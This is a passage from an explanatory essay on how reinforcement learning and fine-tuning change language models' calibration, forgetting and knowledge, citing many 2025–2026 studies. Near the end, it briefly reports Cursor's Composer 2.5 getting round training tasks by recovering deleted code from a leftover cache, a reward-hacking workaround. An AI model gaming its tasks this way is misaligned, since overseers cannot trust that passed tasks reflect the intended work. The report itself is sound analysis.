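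A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. Suppose a model's knowledge supports a 60% chance that the capital of Australia is Canberra and a 40% chance that it is Sydney. If the model answers "Canberra" a fraction $q$ of the time, its average reward by its own estimate is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest when $q = 1$. RL therefore pushes the model to answer "Canberra" every time, and anyone who samples its answers will see complete confidence. The model still favours the right city, but its answers no longer reveal how unsure it was. A quiz contestant loses nothing by this, while a doctor choosing between two drugs needs the odds. The earlier guarantee, that a small excess log loss means a small regret for any decision, depends on those odds too.

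Tuned models may still retain the calibrated probabilities they learned in pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so the format might have caused some of the apparent loss of calibration. The review *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. A permanent loss of calibration wouldn't explain that difference.

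Further training can undo some of the narrowing. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models for calibration, and 8 then gave more varied answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. Multiple-choice results were mixed, and most models scored best before the extra training.

### A map of forgetting

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest measurement of the facts and skills that models lose in post-training. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the versions their training started from, using 12 benchmarks that cover nearly 100 subjects. Average scores can hide losses, because a model that forgets one American president and learns another gets the same score as before. So they checked each question separately and counted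 it as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

Lucky guesses inflate this count. A model may guess an answer correctly before training and guess wrongly afterwards without having forgotten anything. If $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, $k$ is the number of options, and $a$ is the model's accuracy before or after training, the corrected figure is

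$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right).$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Before training, the model gets 20% of the questions wrong. A guess among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so the model should also have guessed $0.20/3 \approx 0.067$ of the questions correctly. Multiplying by the 30% error rate after training gives $0.067 \times 0.30 = 0.02$, which leaves 8% as forgotten. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.)

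The correction may be too small because it assumes that the model gets its earlier lucky guesses wrong at the average rate of 30%. If the model is still guessing on those questions, it will get 75% of them wrong, and luck would account for 5 percentage points instead of 2. However, the count misses some losses, because a model that has forgotten a fact will still guess the answer correctly a quarter of the time.

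| Training | Forgetting | Questions newly answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in all subjects | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Many, especially in mathematics and logic |
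| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varied widely | Varied widely |

Larger models usually forgot less. Overall, Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting than earlier studies, many of which had trained models on a series of unrelated tasks.

The peaks in culture and knowledge may reflect the kind of question. A model can work out the answer to a logic problem in several ways, but it has to recall the name of a festival. Facts like that are also rare in text, and small models barely learn rare facts in the first place. Harmon and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

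The models' answers showed that format caused some of the worst results. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrow collection of code, had consistently high forgetting. When the options were numbers, they wrote the number instead of the letter the grader expected. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the main exception to the low forgetting in reasoning models, often ignored the instructions or wrote random text in several languages. Format also affects the measured gains, because base models often need careful prompting to show what they know. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent improvement came from better instruction following.

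### Why RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

The map grouped SFT and RL together because finished models of both kinds showed similar patterns, though those models had learned different things from different data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods more fairly by training copies of the same model on the same prompts and measuring them once they had improved equally on the new task.

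Researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Reinforcement learning (RL) gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. Because gentler training learns less and forgets less, they trained dozens of copies with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As RL improved the language model on the new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. When supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached the same level on the new task, those scores fell much more, and the difference was greatest for mathematics.

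Shenfeld and colleagues then found that, of the measurements they tried, the best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers to prompts from the new task. A developer can calculate it without listing everything the model used to know. To test it thoroughly, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of an even digit. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised clothing.

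In this toy setting, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%, and changes in activations accounted for 52–55%. In the language models, the curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71%. The sparsity of RL's weight updates, which came from rounding, did not explain forgetting.

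An example shows why RL tends to keep the divergence small. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2 and "9" a probability of 0.3. RL rewards both even digits, so it can remove the "9" and keep the other two in their original proportions, 0.71 and 0.29. The divergence of the new answers from the old ones is then

$$0.71\ln\frac{0.71}{0.5} + 0.29\ln\frac{0.29}{0.2} \approx 0.36,$$

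and no other distribution that is always correct has a smaller one. If an SFT dataset labels every even digit "8", training pushes the probability of "8" towards 1, and the divergence rises to $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$. Both networks would be right every time, but SFT would have changed the original much more. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the correct solution closest to where it started. Their proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor, but in the toy setting this version predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

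If the divergence is what matters, SFT should do just as well as RL with the right data. For the toy task, the researchers could calculate the labels that would make the network always correct with the least possible divergence. In the example above, they would label the picture "4" 71% of the time and "8" 29% of the time. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. Nobody knows how to calculate such labels for a language model, but the result shows that RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on, not from the reward itself.

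RL seems to cause less forgetting than SFT mainly because it trains the model on its own current answers, which is known as on-policy training. On the chemistry questions, a method that sampled answers from the model and trained only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full RL. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its examples from other sources, behaved like SFT.

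In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the difference in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks and on safety. RL caused no noticeable losses, while SFT caused more forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from RL usually made little difference. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found a similar contrast in Qwen3 base models. RL left them with a more balanced set of skills, including fact retrieval, while SFT often strengthened only a few.

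RL can forget less than SFT even though its objective seems more likely to cause forgetting. SFT minimises the KL divergence of the model from the target answers, which severely penalises the model for missing any of them. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, which lets the model concentrate on some good answers and drop others. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods using simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old task towards a new one, RL forgot slightly more. When the model had one curve for each task, RL moved the new curve and left the old one almost unchanged, while SFT took some probability away from the old task. A language model is more like the second case, because it can respond differently to different prompts.

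One result from Chen and colleagues doesn't fit easily with the idea that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. They ran SFT on correct answers that the original model had written itself. According to *RL's Razor*, a model that learned the distribution of those answers perfectly would have the smallest possible divergence, yet the model trained this way still forgot more than one trained with RL. This is probably because it saw a limited number of answers repeatedly and overfit to their wording, so it didn't learn the distribution perfectly. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot much less.

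### Losses during RL in 2026

A particular RL run may do harm even if losses are small on average. Zeng and colleagues tested their three models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, before and after training them to predict their own behaviour.

| Model | Change in percentage points | Score after RL | Score before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.6 | 46.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.6 | 69.7% | 74.3% |
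| GPT-OSS-20B | −5.1 | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The training used no KL penalty and updated only small matrices added to the models. Zeng and colleagues describe the drops as modest, which is fair for a general test, but a drop of five percentage points means one more wrong answer in every twenty questions. The training also rewarded answers in a particular data format, so some of the change may come from how the models formatted their MMLU-Pro answers.

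Longer training can erode skills that RL has taught or strengthened. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix software bugs. To save computing time, they retired a task once all eight of the model's attempts at it succeeded. On a sample of the tasks retired by step 350, the 4-billion-parameter model's average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to about 0.85 at step 500. The larger model, trained on the same collection of tasks with the same settings, stayed at about 0.97.

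Average training reward understated the smaller model's decline because the calculation assumed a perfect score on every retired task. Between steps 250 and 450, the reward fell by only 3.4%, while the model's success rate on a separate test, SWE-bench Verified, fell by 13.4% of its value. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep its old skills while learning the hardest remaining tasks. That explanation would fit the finding that larger models forget less, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it.

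Bian, Gong and colleagues (November 2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, followed the losses through a whole training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and saved 100 versions of it during training. The last version solved 2,808 of the validation questions, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, were each solved by at least three of the saved versions.

Much of that difference may be luck. If a model had a 5% chance of solving a question at each of 100 independent checks, it would have an 88% chance of solving it at least three times. Consecutive versions are not fully independent, so the effect of chance is hard to calculate, but the 4,553 questions do not all represent skills that the model reliably had and then lost.

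Bian and colleagues recovered useful knowledge from earlier saved versions of their models. They trained each model's best version to imitate older ones, but only on the best version's own failed attempts at questions that the older version solved more often. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests rose by 2.8, 7.4 and 2.6 percentage points in three models that ordinary RL had stopped improving. Because the knowledge came from saved copies, these gains don't show whether it was still in the final weights.

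### Bringing old facts back

A stronger test of hidden knowledge uses only the trained model's weights. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., October 2026) describes a case in which forgotten facts came back without any reminder. The researchers trained a small language model on invented biographies, with sentences such as "The hometown of Ann Lee is Boston". All the answers for one group of people came from the first half of a list, and those for a second group came from the second half. The researchers then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from the second half.

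Recall of facts about the first group of people collapsed before the model had learned the new people. Recall partly returned as the model learned the new people, then slowly declined. The model never saw the first group again, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

The collapse came from a shift that affected all the old facts in the same way. Suppose that for one of the old people, the model scores Boston at 5, every other city in the first half of the list at 3 and every city in the second half at 2, and answers with the highest-scoring city. Training on the new people adds 4 to every city in the second half. Because all the sentences have the same form, those scores rise for the old people too. Cities in the second half now score 6 and beat Boston, although Boston still leads its own half. Subtracting the 4 makes Boston the answer again. When Palit and colleagues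 subtracted the average shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

The shift partly reversed without intervention because it eventually interfered with the new facts. The network rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between one person and another. Once the model had learned those differences, training reduced the shift so that the model could use them. The slow decline came instead from separate small changes to each fact that built up, and subtracting the shift did nothing to repair it.

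Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on facts it could already recall. They trained one copy on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, and another on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered in the first copy, but kept falling in the second. A product's name is often a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it.

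For each weight matrix, the researchers split the change that training had made into simple patterns and removed only the strongest. Both copies then recalled most of the lost facts, including the copy that had shown no sign of recovering. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit couldn't have supplied the old facts, because it only removed part of what training had added, so the second copy must still have held most of the facts it seemed to have forgotten. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

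These experiments used supervised training on new facts in a single pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, so they don't show that the same edit would work after RL. Cai and colleagues nearly matched an RL-trained model's accuracy using only the strongest pattern in its changes, so removing that pattern could restore old facts but also remove the new skill.

Other methods need less access to the network. Palit and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to destroy. A developer who wants to give a model a new goal can try all of these methods, and so can someone who has stolen the weights. An agent whose goal changes mid-task, however, can use only the facts that its prompt, tools and reasoning bring out, so a fact that stays hidden may be no more useful to it than one that was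 erased.

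## What happens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training

Step 1 of the argument, that frontier models get most of their knowledge from next-token prediction, was easy to accept when reinforcement learning (RL) was a short final stage. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), the philosopher Toby Ord dates the era of ever-larger pretraining runs to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift towards RL since then. If RL now makes up much of training, it might also supply much of the knowledge, and that knowledge could be tailored to the rewarded task.

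### How much computing goes to RL

Few public figures show RL's share of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts RL at a small fraction of the training cost in the early days of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. For 2026, Anthropic has given a total without separating out RL. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes RL, according to a Twitter clarification noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

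The largest reported share of RL is at Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. Digital Applied, a marketing company's blog, reports that for Composer 1.5 Cursor ran RL 20 times further than for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, Cursor attributed about 85% of the total compute to its own training in a launch graphic. The other 15% presumably covers everything Moonshot did. Cursor's 85% includes further next-token prediction on code, so RL's share was smaller than 85%.

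The K2 Team, by contrast, spent most of its budget on pretraining, so the share evidently varies a lot between developers. The share is probably rising. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL for coding. The extra training still added 5–6 percentage points on many benchmarks. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert warned that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for smaller groups, much as pretraining did at the start of 2023.

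RL's share of spending also differs from its share of arithmetic. During RL, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. To estimate costs, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL uses 5–20%, or as little as 1–10% in their appendix. At 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, a developer that split its money equally between the two would do 29% of its arithmetic in RL.

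Pretraining is also still improving. OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on text from its codebase, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

### Higher scores from the same predictor

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, compared pretraining losses with scores on an internal index that combines many capability tests (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on AI progress. The table combines figures from Radar Digital, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), and a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

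| Models | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3 | Nearly equal | 127, 142.5, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 130, 133, 140 |

The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base model, and it attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training.

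These figures disprove the idea that a model's abilities depend only on how well it predicts text. They are weaker evidence against step 1, which is about knowledge. Developers measure the loss on the base model, before RL, so the loss would be the same however many facts RL later taught. The scores might also have risen without the model learning any new facts. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so a model that learns to reason for longer may score better partly because it retrieves more of what pretraining taught it.

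Better prediction still helps the models that get the most RL. Cursor reports that lowering Composer 2's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL. Shen and colleagues measured the same relationship in chess.

### Bits in a reward and bits in a page

Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for RL, so RL's share is 10%. Then someone finds a way to train an equally good base model with a fiftieth of the compute. Pretraining now takes 1.8 units and RL's share is 85%, although the finished model has the same knowledge as before. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a similar reduction, in which Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute.

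A better comparison is how much information each kind of training can bring into the weights. Magic measured how well open base models predict research papers they hadn't trained on, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had a loss of 0.404 bits per byte. A page of plain English text is about 3,000 bytes, so it contains

$$3{,}000 \times 0.404 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ bits}$$

that the model couldn't have predicted. If the model passes a task with probability $p$, the result carries on average

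$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}.$$

A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit of information, when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model passes once in 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure. Matching the information in one page would therefore take at least 1,200 graded attempts, and about 15,000 at a pass rate of 1%.

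The attempts can also span hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. A one-bit reward spread over 200,000 tokens is 0.000005 bits per token, compared with about 1.6 for research papers, assuming four bytes per token. Even a run that graded 100 million attempts would get no more than 100 million bits from its rewards, about as many as 60 million tokens of such text, whereas the K2 Team pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

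Many of the 1,200 bits are of little use, because they only reflect choices like "begin" over "start", and a model can't learn to predict pure chance. A reward shows whether the model succeeded at something its developers care about. A few such bits can make a large difference if the model already has the ability, since 10 bits are enough to pick one method out of 1,000. In the multiplication experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, the model already knew the method, and RL only had to make it the normal response.

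Strictly, the one-bit limit also applies only to a model working alone. An agent that searches the web reads pages of text, and a reward for its answer can strengthen whatever it wrote after reading them. Developers are adding richer feedback as well. When Composer 2.5 tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor went to that point in the record and inserted a hint listing the available tools. It then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as it gave with it. This adjusts the probabilities of many possible tokens where the mistake happened, while one error among hundreds of tool calls might barely affect the final reward.

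Even so, pass-or-fail rewards teach facts very slowly, and the gap of several orders of magnitude makes it unlikely that RL on such rewards is the main source of a model's facts. The gap is much less of an obstacle to learning skills through RL. Composer 2.5 learned to get round some of its training tasks, in which it had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from a program. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python tool, worked out the file's format and recovered part of the deleted code. The reward favoured this workaround, but it can hardly have taught the model how Python tools store their data. The model probably learned that from text and used it for a goal that nobody had intended.

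Developers can also narrow a model deliberately. *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with engineers from Cursor and Fireworks, centers on the idea that weights have finite capacity, so devoting all of it to software engineering in Cursor would make the model better and cheaper at that job. A developer who follows this advice has no reason to preserve the model's knowledge of unrelated subjects, such as medieval law.

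### Why a general agent must model its world

RL on many different goals might have the opposite effect. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. A goal is a set of desired states and actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, such as "reach the market, then the harbour", and the number of steps in the sequence is its depth. They can also be alternatives, where achieving either of two sequences is enough, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer.

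A competent agent must achieve each goal up to depth $n$ with probability at least $(1-\delta)P^*$, where $P^*$ is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal. With $\delta = 0.5$, it must succeed at least half as often as the best agent would.

Suppose the courier from the earlier example is now an agent that accepts any goal, and a researcher wants to know how often the bus from the depot reaches the harbour. The true answer is 70%, but the researcher can't watch the buses. Instead, the researcher gives the courier a choice between two goals:

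- Take the tram now. Then ride the bus from the depot ten times, returning after each ride, and reach the harbour *at most* $k$ times.
- Take the bus now. Then do the same, but reach the harbour *more than* $k$ times.

The courier's first move shows which outcome it is betting on. With a 70% chance per ride, "more than 6" wins 65% of the time, so the best agent takes the bus when $k = 6$. "At most 7" wins 62% of the time, so it takes the tram when $k = 7$. The researcher asks about each value of $k$, sees the courier switch to the tram at 7 and estimates the probability as $7/10 = 0.7$. Repeating this for every stop, service and destination recovers the whole model of the city from the courier's first moves alone.

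### How skill and depth limit the error

A less skilled courier may bet wrongly when the two chances are close. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose the worse bet only if that bet wins at least half as often as the better one. This allows a mistake at $k = 6$ or $k = 7$, but not at $k = 5$, where the worse bet wins 15% of the time and the better one wins 85%. The change could therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, which puts the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. With 100 rides instead of ten, the estimate at the same skill level is between 0.68 and 0.72.

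In general, for $N$ rides and a true probability $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

The better bet wins at least half the time, so a competent agent can choose the worse bet only if that bet wins with probability at least $(1-\delta)/2$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far $k$ can be from the average number of arrivals, $Np$, before the worse bet's chance of winning falls below that threshold. The general error bound that Richens and colleagues prove also shrinks as goals get deeper. For any fixed $\delta$ below 1, enough depth makes the error as small as one likes. Even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore have an accurate model if it succeeds at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

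The bound is weak for rare events. If the bus goes to the wrong stop once in 1,000 rides, then with 100 rides and $\delta = 0.5$ the error could be 0.006, six times the true probability. The courier could treat the event as impossible and still count as competent. Next-token prediction has a similar weakness because it gives little weight to things that rarely come up.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needn't have any model that a researcher could extract if it only has to achieve goals at its next step. To reach the harbour in one ride, the courier must know that the bus is more likely to get there than the tram, but it would choose the bus whether the chances were 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%.

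In experiments, the researchers relaxed the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal, using agents that had a low average failure rate but could fail completely at some goals. The method still recovered accurate models, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

### Narrow rewards and varied ones

RL can therefore produce broad knowledge without any prediction loss if it makes an agent competent at enough different goals. RL on a narrow set of goals may not, because many wrong models can be value equivalent for a few goals. The theorem applies only to an agent that has become competent. It doesn't guarantee that RL will make an agent competent, and an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives.

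On this account, the variety of training tasks matters more than RL's share of compute. Developers seem to be increasing that variety. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to subjects besides mathematics and coding. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. But a thousand coding environments with the same kind of test might require little more of a model than one would.

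Language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions well. The theorem requires that an agent can get from every state to every other, but an agent can't unsend an email. The rules of the world must also stay fixed, while websites and software change all the time. The agent must see the complete state, but a language model sees only what is in its prompt. The proof uses an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. A developer can arrange this by always taking the most likely token, but users normally get sampled answers, which can vary.

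Competence is the hardest condition to check. Nobody has tested a language model on every sequence of goals up to some depth, even in a small world. A model could be excellent at repairing programs but very bad at deliberately breaking one exactly seven times out of ten. Few developers would reward that skill, but it is the kind of goal that reveals a probability. The theorem is best read as describing a limit, in which the closer an agent comes to handling any goal in a setting, the less room there is for gaps in its knowledge of that setting.

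### Rewards for predicting what happens next

RL can reward accurate predictions instead of completed tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, trains language models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent. The model reads the history and the agent's latest action, such as a command typed into a terminal, and writes what should appear on the screen. To predict that a Python script will run out of memory, for instance, it has to work out how large the script's tables will be. The seven kinds of environment include web search, software engineering and Android phones.

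The team trained the models in three stages, using more than ten million records of agents at work. It first continued pretraining on the records, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to reason before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions according to how closely they matched the environment's actual response, as scored by fixed rules and by a judge using written criteria. On a benchmark the team built from real interactions between agents and environments, the trained models predicted responses better than existing frontier models.

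Training on prediction before the usual RL for agents also improved results on seven benchmarks, including fixing software bugs and searching the web. Agents trained in the model's simulations improved too, in some cases by more than agents trained only in real environments. The team could deliberately make the simulations harder, for example by returning only part of a search result so that the agent had to make another request.

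This kind of training addresses a weakness of ordinary text, which often doesn't show what an action causes. Qwen-AgentWorld learns from records in which each action is followed by its result, which is closer to what a decision requires. But most of those actions came from agents trying to finish a task, so the records may have the same gaps as the taxi routes through Manhattan. An agent with an unusual goal would type commands that those agents seldom type. The team also collected recordings of people's terminal sessions from public sources, which should cover some of the more unusual commands.

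Developers can also bring RL into pretraining itself. In *RLP* (2025), Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at NVIDIA had a model write a short chain of reasoning before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is the improvement in the prediction,

$$r = \ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \ln \bar p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}),$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Suppose the copy gives "rain" a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.8 after thinking about the forecast. If the next word is indeed "rain", the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. Reasoning that makes the right word less likely gets a negative reward. Nobody has to supply a question or check an answer, because the text itself is the check.

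The method raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Those benchmarks favour explicit reasoning, so they don't measure whether the method also helps a model learn more about festivals or family law. The reward doesn't favour any of these subjects. A model trained mostly this way would spend most of its compute on RL, but its loss would still contain no task reward.
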